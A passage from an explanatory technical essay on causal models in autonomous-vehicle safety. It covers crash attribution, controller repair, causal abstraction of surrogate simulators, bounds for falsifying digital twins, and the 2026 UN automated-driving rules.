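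DeCaF trains a surrogate on earlier tests to predict whether an input will pass, uses it to find a passing input close to the failing one, and checks the result in the simulator. Ghazal and colleagues call the surrogate a causal model, although by their own account it captures correlations, so the evidence that the changed input works comes from the final simulation. Their best version corrected 59% of failing tests for a line of cars following one another and 93% each for the gearbox and an adaptive cruise control, an average of 82%.

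They also check whether a correction includes unnecessary changes by restoring one input signal at a time to its original value and seeing whether the failure returns. This is close to AC3, but it restores each signal as a whole, so it could miss an unneeded change to the throttle in one period if another throttle change was essential.

Yaacov and colleagues compared DeCaF with a method that uses a third of its simulator runs to find necessary explanations and then moves only the obstacles in them. With 400 runs per crash, this method's changes were smaller than DeCaF's in 74 of the 75 combinations. On the LiteRacer tracks, both this method and random changes always succeeded, but the random changes were larger. MetaDrive was the only environment in which the method's success rate was clearly better than that of random changes.

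A success in this comparison means that the car avoids the original failure. By the definition of a necessary explanation, hitting a different obstacle would also count as a success. Considering only the original failure makes sense for reproducing a crash, but an engineer who wants to prevent one should require the car to reach the end of the track.

### Repairing a learned controller

Moving an obstacle can help an investigator understand a crash, but the manufacturer usually has to change the car. An earlier study, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues' *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), looks for the cause in the behaviour of the learned component itself. Its test case is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must roll back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. A neural network chooses the force from the car's position and speed.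 From one starting point, the car failed to reach the top within 110 time steps. The repair takes five steps:

1. Record the network's behaviour as a table. Lu and colleagues divided the possible positions and speeds into 252 cells and the force into 20 levels.
2. Turn the table into a causal model with yes-or-no variables such as "in this cell, the force is at least level 7". A larger change in force then changes more variables.
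3. Try random tables until the simulated car succeeds, then undo as many of the changes as possible while it still succeeds. The remaining changes identify the actual cause.
4. Translate the result back into a controller.
5. Put this controller in place of the original.

The method produced three repaired controllers, and all three reached the top. Lu and colleagues describe one in detail. It differs from the original in 153 of the 252 cells, and they conclude that the network's outputs in those cells caused the failure. This set seems too large. The controller uses one cell per time step, so a run of 110 steps can use at most 110 cells, and at least 43 of the changes could not have affected the result. The car would still reach the top without those changes, so the set does not meet AC3.

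If the random search finds nothing, Lu and colleagues infer that the cause probably lies elsewhere. After (1/p − 1) × 1.96² failures in a row, which is 3,838 failures for p = 0.001, they can say with 95% confidence that at most a fraction p of all tables would work. But a thousandth of the 20²⁵² possible tables is still an enormous number, as they acknowledge in general terms. A working controller could be easy for an engineer to design even if it is very rare among random tables.

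A successful repair does not show that the controller was the weakest part. If the example car's brakes were worn, a planner that drove more slowly could prevent the collision, and a method that can change only the planner would identify the planner as the cause. The repair also covers only one starting point, and Lu and colleagues warn that the new controller may fail from others. The later work on obstacles and Simulink models leaves the controller unchanged, which avoids this risk but does not repair the controller.

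### A stopped car on the freeway

A freeway crash in San Francisco shows what the definitions add and what they leave open. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo onto a freeway that it was not qualified to use, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo described what followed in a crash report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. The car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance, where there was no shoulder. Two buses and two cars joined the freeway and passed it safely. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV joined, moved into the next lane and touched a pickup truck. Nothing touched the Waymo, but the pickup broke through the barrier and fell to the road below, and its passengers reported minor injuries.

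A small model needs two equations:

- SUV changes lane := the Waymo blocks the right-hand lane
- Collision := SUV changes lane AND a pickup is alongside AND the SUV does not give way

In this model, the stopped Waymo, the position of the pickup and the SUV driver's failure to give way are all but-for causes, each with a responsibility of 1. The only sufficient explanation consists of all three. The four vehicles passed safely, so the stopped car was not enough to cause a collision by itself, but that does not rule it out as a cause of this one.

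The first equation is the weakest point, because the SUV driver might have changed lanes even if the right-hand lane had been clear. We also cannot tell from the record whether the rain was a cause, since that depends on whether the drivers would have kept control on a dry road.

Distance-weighted responsibility would not help much here. It would score the pickup's timing near the top, because the collision would probably not have happened if the pickup had arrived a second or two earlier. But nobody could use that score to prevent the next crash, whereas Waymo can correct a routing error.

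Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and attributed most to other drivers. This crash was one of only two in which nothing hit the Waymo, so a review limited to impacts with the Waymo would have missed it. Waymo later offered freeway rides to the public. It suspended them in November 2026 after California banned its driverless cars from freeways because of other incidents (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

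### The choice of variables

A common objection to actual causality is that the analyst can change the answer by changing the variables. In the freeway model, the routing error is not a cause because neither equation includes it. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the car was operating within its design limits, which is hard to reconcile with Understanding AI's account. An analyst who relied on that report might not think to add a variable for the route. Similarly, the pedestrian is not a cause in Kacianka's model of the Tempe crash because the model includes no alternative to her crossing where she did.

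Omitting a factor can change the answer, and so can grouping objects differently. Suppose a row of five cones causes a car to crash, and only removing all five would have prevented it. If the analyst treats the row as one obstacle, its responsibility is 1, but if the analyst treats the cones separately, each has a responsibility of 1/5.

Adding detail to a model can also change which events count as causes. In the lorry crash, the emergency system was a cause because the investigator could hold the planner's brake signal at "off". Suppose a simpler model has no brake signals and states only that the car brakes if either system mistakes the shadow for a pedestrian. Each mistake then has a responsibility of 1/2. In the detailed model, the emergency system's mistake has a responsibility of 1 and the planner's has 0. The detailed model is better because it includes the order of events, but an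 analyst with only the simpler model could not notice the problem.

The objection is much weaker against but-for statements. Adding correct detail about the route or the cones does not change whether the statement "the collision would not have happened if the Waymo had stayed off the freeway" is true. The analyst still has to specify the alternative, since a Waymo that had continued at freeway speed might have caused a different crash. It therefore seems best for a safety report to state which changes would have prevented the harm, and to give a responsibility score only with the list of variables used to compute it. An investigator can then add a missing variable, such as the route, and see whether the score changes.

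## When a simplified model gives the right answer about an intervention

The choice of variables affects predictions as well as responsibility scores. For example, the delay D in the braking model combines the time the network takes to detect the pedestrian with the time the brakes then take to act. An engineer with a more detailed model that separates the two times can check whether combining them changes the predictions.

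The engineer can intervene in the detailed model, run it and then simplify the result. Or the engineer can translate the intervention into simplified terms first and run the simplified model. The simplification is sound if both routes give the same answer. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this idea into a definition. Let τ be the rule that translates detailed states into simplified ones (here, adding the two times), and let ω be the rule that translates interventions. The simplified model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i on an agreed list:

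- τ(outcomes of the detailed model under do(i)) = outcomes of the simplified model under do(ω(i))

When the models involve chance, "outcomes" means the whole probability distribution. The definition also requires that if an engineer can add a second intervention to a first in the detailed model, their translations can be combined in the same way in the simplified model.

Suppose the brakes do nothing for a moment after the command and then act at full strength. The car keeps its speed of 15 metres per second during both detection and this brake delay, so only the sum of the two times affects the stopping distance. On a dry road, the car stops after 22.1 metres whether detection takes 0.3 seconds and the brake delay 0.1, or each takes 0.2. A simplified model that keeps only the sum therefore gives the same stopping distance as the detailed model for every intervention that sets both times.

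Now suppose the braking force builds up evenly from zero during the second period. The car slows down while the force builds, so a tenth of a second of build-up adds only about half as much distance as a tenth of a second of late detection. If detection takes 0.9 seconds and the build-up 0.1, the car needs 30.3 metres and hits the pedestrian. If detection takes 0.6 seconds and the build-up 0.4, it stops after 28 metres. Both cases translate to do(D = 1), so no simplified model that contains only the sum of the two times can predict both outcomes correctly.

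### Cholesterol, voters and energy

Medical researchers once made the same kind of mistake with total cholesterol. Some experiments found that raising it increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which they describe as harmful, and HDL, which they describe as protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart.

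*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example with 99 voters in three groups. Members of the same group respond to two campaign advertisements in the same way. The simplified model contains only the number of votes from each group and the winner. If the only interventions are to show or withhold the advertisements, intervening on the simplified model gives the same result as intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying. But an intervention that fixes one person's vote has no counterpart in the simplified model, because the rest of the group can still vote either way and so the group's total isn't fixed.

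A simplification is thus sound only for a particular list of interventions, and a short list makes the test too easy to pass. Beckers and Halpern point out that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other if each describes only one set of circumstances and the list contains only "do nothing". They propose stricter definitions, in which intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then applying the translated intervention, whatever the probabilities of the circumstances. The translation of interventions must also follow from the translation of states.

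Even a familiar simplification can fail the stricter test. In another example, the detailed model contains an object's speed, height and mass, and the simplified model contains only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass changes both energies without fixing either at a particular value, so the stricter rule translates it as no intervention. The simplification works if the engineer always sets speed, height and mass together.

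### Two surrogates that fit every recorded run

An engineer who wants a fast surrogate for a slow simulator usually fits it to recorded runs. Suppose in every recorded run of the braking simulator, detection took 0.4 seconds on a dry road and 0.8 seconds on a wet one. Surrogate A predicts a collision whenever detection takes more than 0.6 seconds, and surrogate B predicts one whenever the road is wet.

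| Road and delay | In the recorded runs? | Simulator | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 0.4 s | Yes | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Wet, 0.8 s | Yes | Collides | Collides | Collides |
| Wet, 0.4 s | No | Stops | Stops | Collides |
| Dry, 0.8 s | No | Stops | Collides | Stops |

Both surrogates reproduce every recorded run perfectly, and more runs of the same kind would not distinguish them. But each is wrong about one of the two interventions on the delay. An engineer who relied on surrogate B would conclude that a faster detector would not help in the rain.

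*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train surrogates against this kind of error. Exact agreement is usually out of reach, so Dyer and colleagues measure how far apart the two routes end up. Their abstraction error is the average difference between the two resulting distributions over a chosen mix of interventions. The user fixes τ, for instance by deciding to count infected people instead of following each one. Training then works as follows:

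1. Draw an intervention at random from the mix, run the simulator under it and translate the result into simplified terms.
2. Repeat this to build up a training set.
3. Adjust the surrogate and the translation of interventions together until the surrogate assigns the recorded results as high a probability as possible.

Their test case was an epidemic on a grid, where infected cells can infect their neighbours. A lockdown sets the chance of infection to zero for five time steps. They tried three surrogates: a standard set of epidemic equations, a neural network, and the equations with a network added to correct them. They trained each surrogate once on runs without lockdowns and once on a mix of runs with and without them. The table gives the median squared errors from five repeats, in units of 0.1.

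| Surrogate | Mixed test, trained without lockdowns | Mixed test, trained with | No-lockdown test, trained without lockdowns | No-lockdown test, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 49.4 | 3.48 | 2.95 | 4.13 |
| Equations and network | 18.5 | 3.35 | 2.52 | 3.59 |
| Equations | 22.4 | 8.15 | 4.36 | 18.4 |

Training on lockdowns reduced the error on the mixed test by a factor of 3 to 14. In one example, the equations with a network predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections when they were trained without lockdowns. In the simulator, any lockdown was better than none, but the network trained without lockdowns never ranked "no lockdown" as the worst option, and in one of five repeats it ranked it as the best.

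Dyer and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on runs without lockdowns as minor. That is fair for the two surrogates that contain a network, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled. These equations have no adjustable parts of their own, so a single learned translation of interventions had to work for runs both with and without lockdowns.

Surrogates trained without lockdowns unsurprisingly mispredicted their effects. The experiment mainly shows that the training runs should include the interventions the engineer will ask about. It doesn't show that a surrogate trained on one kind of intervention can predict another, since the mixed test used the same kinds as the mixed training. The surrogates were also only about three times faster than the simulator, though the speedup might be larger for a detailed driving simulator.

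The average error can also be small when the error on a single intervention is large. At most a tenth of the interventions in the mix can have an error ten times the average or more, but that tenth could include the one that matters, such as switching off the emergency brake. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which introduced approximate versions of the two-route test, used the worst case instead of the average. The worst case seems better for a safety analysis, even though it is harder to train for.

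In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) later compared more than thirty measures of a finished surrogate's quality. They collected ten simulated systems with agreed simplified explanations and deliberately broke some of the explanations. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the sound explanations from the broken ones, and only if they also altered the variables that the explanation leaves out. For the car, this means changing the pedestrian's coat in the detailed simulator, even though the surrogate has no variable for coats, and checking that the result stays the same. Their own measure passed every test, and its value can stabilize after as few as 30 sampled interventions. However, people already knew the right explanation for these ten systems, and nobody knows it for a neural network that detects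 pedestrians.

### Fog, dusk and a dirty lens

So far, both routes have been tested only inside a computer. *Heads or Tails* (2025) extends the test to a simulator and the real system it represents, but it compares the simulator with an observer's model of that system. Someone still has to establish how that model relates to actions on a real street.

Suppose a safety model has a variable for visibility, defined as the greatest distance at which a person looking at the camera's images can make out a pedestrian. Fog, dusk and a dirty lens can all reduce it to 50 metres. Fog reduces contrast, especially at a distance. At dusk the images are dark and grainy, but headlights help. A smear on the lens hides the same part of every image, so a pedestrian behind it may stay hidden in successive images. Fog can also impair a lidar, while dusk and a smear on the camera's lens do not.

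Suppose the network misses 40% of pedestrians in fog and 15% at dusk. If 80% of the logged low-visibility images were taken at dusk and the rest in fog, the miss rate across those images is 20%. A model with a single arrow from visibility to misses will predict 20% under do(visibility = low), which is too low for fog and too high for dusk.

A track test may not expose the problem, because the engineer who built the model can object that the test changed more than visibility. Suppose the tester fills the track with fog and measures 40%. The engineer replies that fog also changed how the network responds to a given visibility, so this was not a pure intervention on visibility. The tester tries again at dusk, measures 15% and hears the same objection. The engineer accepts the intervention as correct only when the tester mixes dusk and fog in the same proportions as the logs and measures 20%.

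Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that this way of arguing makes a model impossible to refute. They prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when it has the predicted result, every causal model that fits the ordinary data is valid. That includes a model in which missed pedestrians cause low visibility.

The engineer's rule is hard to avoid because it follows from four requirements that each look reasonable:

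- An action that has exactly the result predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- An action that creates dependencies the causal graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that accepting all four requirements leads to the circular rule, so at least one must be dropped. They examine several options. Without the second requirement, an action can count as do(visibility = low) if it makes visibility low when it would otherwise have varied, whatever else it does. Fog and dusk then both count, and either test refutes the model. Dropping the first requirement allows a rule that admits only interventions that disconnect the variables they set from their usual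 causes. A result that only a partial intervention could explain can then count against the model.

Both rules are strict, because almost any real action has side effects. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may reject sensible models if the set of possible actions is large. A milder rule counts only the simplest action that sets the variable, but it requires a definition of "simplest". In their example, a person can go to one of three places on the left, two of which give a reward. A model predicts a reward two times out of three for going left. This is correct if the simplest action is to pick one of the three at random, but wrong if it is to walk to the nearest place, which gives no reward. For visibility, the simplest action might be to wait for dusk or to smear grease on the lens, and the model doesn't specify which.

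Passing the two-route test does not remove the difficulty. Jørgensen and colleagues take a number that is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 and recode it as two binary digits. The recoding satisfies one of Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions, and the simplified model treats the digits as independent. But if every available action sets the whole number, nobody can set one digit without also setting the other, and the model's prediction for setting a single digit fails. They add that justifying an intervention by pointing to a more detailed model raises the same question about that model, until the meaning of an intervention is beyond doubt, as when an engineer overwrites a value inside a neural network. A line of code that sets the fog density in a simulator is similarly clear as code, but it is less clear what real weather it represents.

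Jørgensen and colleagues note that, in practice, test protocols and shared background knowledge often settle which actions count. Before the test, a safety team can write down which actions it will accept as ways of producing low visibility. Replacing visibility with separate variables for fog density, daylight and dirt on the lens would be better still, because the team could then test a separate prediction for each.

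### Reducing the miss rate by half

Safety measures can be just as ambiguous. If a manufacturer promises to halve the detector's 10% miss rate, an engineer might enter this as do(miss rate = 5%). Developers could reach that target by lowering the detection threshold, training on more images or adding a second sensor.

The earlier example of clustered misses shows why the simplified variable fails the two-route test. The detector misses the pedestrian in 90% of images from the 1% of scenes with a low sun. Five misses in a row have a probability of about 0.0059, almost all of it from those scenes. If a lower threshold recovers only pedestrians whom the network had nearly detected, all of them in ordinary scenes, the average miss rate falls to 5% but the chance of five misses in a row hardly changes. If the developers instead add a sensor that independently catches half of the missed pedestrians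 in each image, whatever the light, the average is again 5%, but five misses in a row become 32 times rarer.

The effect of adding training images depends on what they show. If new images taken in low sun eliminated every miss in low-sun scenes, five misses in a row would become about 900 times rarer. But the average miss rate would fall only from 10% to 9.1%, and the manufacturer would have broken its promise.

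The side effects differ too. A lower threshold causes more needless braking, and retraining can make the network miss people it used to find. If combining two sensors takes an extra tenth of a second, the car travels another 1.5 metres before braking. An engineer whose model has no arrows for these effects could dismiss each of them by saying that the developers changed something besides the miss rate. This defence is circular, as it was with visibility, and would make the promise impossible to test.

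The remedy is to make each measure a separate variable, with arrows to misses in each kind of scene, false detections and delay. Engineers can work out many of the effects of a new threshold by applying it to stored detection scores, but they need new measurements for a new sensor or a retrained network.

An engineer can still use the intervention do(miss rate = 5%) to estimate how much an improvement might help, provided they try different ways of distributing the remaining misses. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is about 0.0000003. If the detector misses every image in 5% of scenes and none in the rest, the chance is 0.05, more than eight times what it was before the improvement.

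## What data can and cannot confirm about the model

Once an engineer has replaced a vague variable such as "miss rate" with specific measures, the model makes predictions that data could contradict. Logs of ordinary driving are the easiest data to collect, and a large fleet produces an enormous amount of them. These logs can show that a model is wrong about an intervention, but in general they cannot establish that it is right, no matter how many miles they cover.

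*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2023) defines correctness for a digital twin, a simulation that predicts how a particular real process will respond to actions. A twin is interventionally correct if, for every starting situation and every sequence of actions, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the outcomes the real process would produce. Suppose 4% of real encounters on wet roads would end in a collision with a detection delay of 0.4 seconds. A correct twin has to produce collisions in 4% of the matching runs, but it doesn't have to predict which encounters end in a collision. This is enough to compare two planners, but not to replay a particular accident.

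### The driver who takes over

Suppose a company tests its cars with a safety driver on board. It records a near miss whenever a pedestrian steps out close in front of the car, whatever happens next. In 200 of 1,000 near misses, the car brakes by itself, and 10 of those end in a crash. In the other 800, the driver takes over first. The company wants to remove the driver, so it needs to know how often the car would crash if it always had to brake by itself.

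Two models fit the log exactly but disagree about how often the car would crash without driver takeovers. In one, it would crash in 5% of all near misses, including those in which the driver took over. In the other, drivers take over in the hardest moments, and the car alone would have crashed in 61% of those, which brings the overall rate across near misses to about 50%. More driving with the same drivers would not show which model is right.

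The confounder is whatever the driver noticed but no sensor recorded, such as a child about to chase a ball. It made the takeover more likely and the encounter more dangerous. Cornish and colleagues prove more generally that if the recorded actions sometimes differ from the ones the engineer is asking about, even infinitely many recordings do not determine what the latter would lead to, unless the engineer adds assumptions.

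The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, extends this to Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the higher levels determine the lower ones because a complete set of counterfactuals fixes the effect of every intervention, and observation is the case in which nobody intervenes. The theorem concerns the opposite direction. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it as showing that observational data leave interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined for almost all structural causal models. "Almost all" here means that exceptions exist, but a model picked at random would practically never be one.

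Logs are still useful. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) states that *some* higher-level questions cannot be answered from lower-level information. Others are identifiable, meaning that an engineer can compute the answer from the data and stated assumptions. In the earlier brightness example, the effect of light was identifiable because weather, the only confounder, was in both the graph and the log.

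### Between 1% and 81%

Without any assumption about why the driver took over, the log still limits the answer. The economist Charles Manski published the calculation in 1990. The engineer keeps the outcomes that the log contains and fills in the missing ones with the best case and then the worst:

- Lowest possible crash rate = 20% × 5% + 80% × 0% = 1%
- Highest possible crash rate = 20% × 5% + 80% × 100% = 81%

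The true rate lies in this range however well or badly the drivers chose when to act. A model that predicts 90% is therefore wrong, but one that predicts 5% or 50% may be right.

Cornish and colleagues build their method on this asymmetry. They look for cases in which a twin must be wrong instead of trying to certify it, an approach they borrow from Karl Popper. For each case, they check whether the twin's average outcome lies inside the range. If it lies outside, the twin is wrong, and the engineer learns where and in which direction. An outcome inside the range does not confirm that the twin is correct.

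The width of the range is the share of encounters in which somebody acted differently, here 80 percentage points. If the car had braked by itself in 98% of near misses, again with crashes in 5% of them, the range would run from 4.9% to 6.9%. A prediction of 8% would then be wrong, although it is only 3 points from the logged rate. In the original example, the log does not rule out a prediction of 50%, which is 45 points away. A simulator's closeness to the logged rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the log contradicts it.

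The range itself is uncertain because the log is finite. Cornish and colleagues compute confidence limits for the range and for the twin's average, and reject the twin only if the two sets of limits do not overlap. With their more cautious formula, refuting the prediction of 90% would require about 230 near misses in the same proportions as in the log, plus a very large number of simulated runs.

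Manski's range gets very wide for questions about a long sequence of actions, because few recordings follow the whole sequence. Cornish and colleagues' main mathematical result helps by letting the engineer focus on cases that develop in a certain way. Suppose the question is what happens if the car brakes by itself for two seconds. In another set of 1,000 near misses, the driver takes over during the first second in 50. In 400 of the remaining 950, the car slows below 10 metres per second by the end of that second. It keeps braking by itself in 380 of these 400, and 9 of those 380 end in a crash.

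The engineer wants the crash rate for encounters in which the car, left alone, would slow this much in the first second. Nobody knows how many of the 50 early takeovers belong in that group, so the calculation includes all 50, first with the best outcome and then with the worst. The range runs from 9/450 to (9 + 20 + 50)/450, or 2% to about 18%. If the driver took over in 500 of the 550 slower-braking cases, Manski's range for all 1,000 near misses would be 57 percentage points wide.

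Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten their range without further assumptions. They also prove that the method needs measurements to be grouped, for example as "below 10 metres per second". For one exact value of a continuous measurement, the engineer generally learns nothing from the data beyond the worst case.

### A simulated patient

Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body that its developers had checked against values from the medical literature and expert opinion. The real data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and covered the first four hours of care for 11,677 patients with sepsis. Doctors gave these patients fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the researchers sorted the doses into 25 combinations. A doctor who sees that a patient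 looks unwell may choose a stronger treatment without recording why, just as a safety driver may take over without recording why.

The researchers used 583 patients to choose which cases to test and kept the other 11,094 for the tests. They examined 14 quantities, such as heart rate and skin temperature. Unlike a crash rate, these have no natural worst case, so the researchers limited each one to the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the readings in the smaller group. They tested 1,442 hypotheses, each stating that Pulse's average was not too low, or not too high, for a certain group of patients after certain treatments. They generated 26,115 simulated patient histories and corrected for the number of tests, so that the chance of any false rejection was at most 5%.

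The tests rejected hypotheses about 10 of the 14 quantities. The table compares some of the results with those from Manski's simpler range.

| Quantity | Rejected with the new range | Rejected with Manski's range |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Glucose in blood | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |

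Pulse consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose, which gives its developers a starting point for corrections. The tests rejected only about 6% of all the hypotheses, but many of the remaining ranges may have been too wide to catch an error, so this result doesn't show that Pulse is 94% correct.

The study also contains a real example of a misleading match. Cornish and colleagues plotted Pulse's average blood bicarbonate beside the recorded average for two combinations of patients and treatments. The test rejected Pulse after the first hour in the combination where the averages matched more closely, but never rejected it in the other.

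The method assumes that the recordings are independent and that conditions stay the same after the test. Independence is easier to defend for hospital patients than for near misses, which may repeatedly involve the same junction, driver and software version.

### Narrowing the range

A range from 1% to 81% is of little use to a company deciding whether to remove its drivers. The engineer needs either assumptions or better data to narrow it.

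If the engineer assumes that drivers take over only in encounters at least as dangerous as the ones they leave to the car, then the car alone would crash in at least 5% of the takeovers. The overall rate is then between 5% and 81%, and a model that predicts 3% is wrong. If the engineer also assumes that the takeovers are at most four times as dangerous, the car alone would crash in at most 20% of them, and the upper limit falls to 1% + 80% × 20%, or 17%. Cornish and colleagues mention such sensitivity analysis as a possible extension, and note that its conclusions hold only if the assumptions do. The engineer would need to justify the factor of four, and it is hard to think of a good justification.

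Logged inputs are more convincing. If the company saved the camera images and the planner's commands, it can check what the car was about to do when the driver took over. Suppose that in 600 of the 800 takeovers the planner had already commanded full braking, early enough to stop at the measured speed and grip. The car would have avoided a crash in those encounters, provided that the brakes worked and the pedestrian did nothing unexpected. The worst case now applies only to the other 200, so the range shrinks to between 1% and 21%. This refutes the prediction of 50% using only the braking equation, which engineers can test separately. Running the company's whole simulator on the 800 takeovers would give a single number instead of a range, but would rely on the simulator whose accuracy is being tested.

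Known decision rules also help. Hidden confounding disappears if whoever chooses the action uses only recorded information, perhaps with some independent randomness. Software can meet this condition, unlike a human driver. If the planner chooses how hard to brake from the speed and the detection score, and the log contains both, an engineer can compare encounters with equal speeds and scores. But if the rule has no random element, equal speeds and scores always lead to the same braking, so the log contains nothing to compare. For example, if a planner always brakes at scores above 0.5, the log has no record of what happens when a car does not brake at a score of 0.6.

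Cornish and colleagues point out that there can also be no hidden confounder in a process without randomness if the recorded history and the action together determine what happens next. That assumption may be close enough to the truth for brake pressure and deceleration, but it is not plausible for pedestrian behavior.

The most reliable remedy is a randomised trial. On a test track, an engineer can toss a coin before each run to decide whether the car uses the old detector or the new one, so nothing about the encounter can influence the choice. This gives solid evidence, but only about a dummy pedestrian on that track. A company most needs to know about emergencies on public roads, where it could not reasonably ask safety drivers to keep their hands off the wheel in a random half of them.

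### Arrows learned from a water-treatment plant

So far the engineer has used data to test an existing model. The engineer can also use data to test individual arrows, or to suggest which arrows to draw.

*Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (Homaei, Tarif and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study in which Somers and colleagues used counterfactual analysis on a robotic arm to confirm causal links and detect faults. Causal graphs suit such tests because they predict both effects and their absence. If a graph has an arrow from an arm's load to its motor current, changing only the load should normally change the current. If no path of arrows runs from the motor's temperature to the load, heating the motor should not change the load. An engineer can run thousands of these checks on a digital twin, but they only show whether the twin agrees with the graph. The engineer still has to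 test the real arm to find out whether the graph is right.

Homaei and colleagues learned a whole graph from recordings. Their main data came from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use to study cyberattacks. It has 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves, whose values were recorded once a second over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 41 attacks.

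The PC algorithm, a standard causal discovery method, begins by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the two variables are statistically independent, or become so once the algorithm holds some other variables fixed. For example, flow and pressure may rise and fall together only because the plant switches between normal operation and cleaning. If the data include the operating mode, the algorithm can hold it fixed and remove the connection. Otherwise, the connection may stay.

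Independence tests often cannot determine the direction of an arrow. The same log can fit both rain causing slow detection and slow detection causing rain, as in the earlier example of the two Bayesian networks. *The Causal Description Gap* notes that standard methods therefore identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence, meaning they find a family of graphs that imply the same independences. Homaei and colleagues chose directions using time order, physics and control logic. Time order helps less when a cause acts within the second between two readings. The algorithm also looks back only five one-second steps, so it can detect slower influences only through intermediate variables.

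The finished graph has 127 arrows, and the evidence for them is mixed:

- Homaei and colleagues report that 90.8% of the arrows obey known physical relationships. But they had already used physical rules to orient the arrows, so a high score is partly built in.
- On artificial data from a known graph of the same size, the method recovered most of the arrows. That graph had only 45 arrows, however, which makes it much sparser than the one learned from the plant.
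- They compared the model's predictions with 23 changes that operators had made in the recorded data, across the plants they studied, and report accuracies of 92% to 96%. This is the most relevant test, but 23 changes cannot cover 127 arrows, and operators may have made them in response to something the sensors missed.

The system's graph is useful for detecting unusual behaviour and tracing its source. On SWaT, the system scored 0.944 on a measure that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of attacks found, against 0.928 for the next best method. It also named the right source of an anomaly 78% of the time, compared with 49% for the best of three standard explanation methods. However, an alarm can work even if some arrows in the graph are reversed, because it only needs to detect that readings no longer fit together. If an engineer closes a valve because of a reversed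 arrow, the action will not have the expected effect.

Homaei and colleagues also report that defences chosen by counterfactual analysis reduce the success of attacks by 73%. The attacks are recordings that nobody can launch again at a defended plant, so this figure presumably depends on the learned model being right.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Safety engineers mostly care about events too rare to appear in a test. A car with failure rate p passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a car completes all n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. To show that a car hits fewer than one pedestrian in a million encounters, a company would need three million encounters without a collision, or about 4.7 million with one.

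Independence matters as much here as it did for consecutive images. Suppose the 3,000 runs are ten small variations on each of 300 scenes. If the variations of a scene nearly always have the same outcome, the test is equivalent to little more than 300 independent trials, and the limit is closer to 1%.

Simulation makes large values of n easy to reach, but the limit then applies to the simulated car. After a million clean runs, that limit is three failures per million runs, or 0.0003%. If the engineer can show only that the simulator's failure rate is within 0.1 percentage points of the real one, the limit for the real car is 0.1003%. Another million clean runs would lower it only to 0.10015%.

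The same shortage of data makes it hard to show that the simulator is accurate about rare failures. Suppose a simulator predicts one crash in 100,000 encounters and the true rate is ten times higher. A log of 10,000 independent encounters has a 37% chance of containing no crash. A single crash would not be strong evidence against the simulator, because even at the predicted rate there is about a 10% chance of at least one. These figures assume there is no safety driver, whose presence would confound the log.

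Engineers often use more frequent warning signs instead. In October 2026 the European Commission presented work on such indicators to a UN working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. These are good scores for monitoring a fleet, but they measure an association and don't show how many crashes a manufacturer would prevent by making its cars keep a longer distance.

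### What regulators ask for

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted common rules for automated driving in two forms, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. UN News (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the participating countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object, and a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, for the global version, each country that signed the underlying agreement, including the United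 States, decides how much of the regulation to put into national law and can decline in writing.

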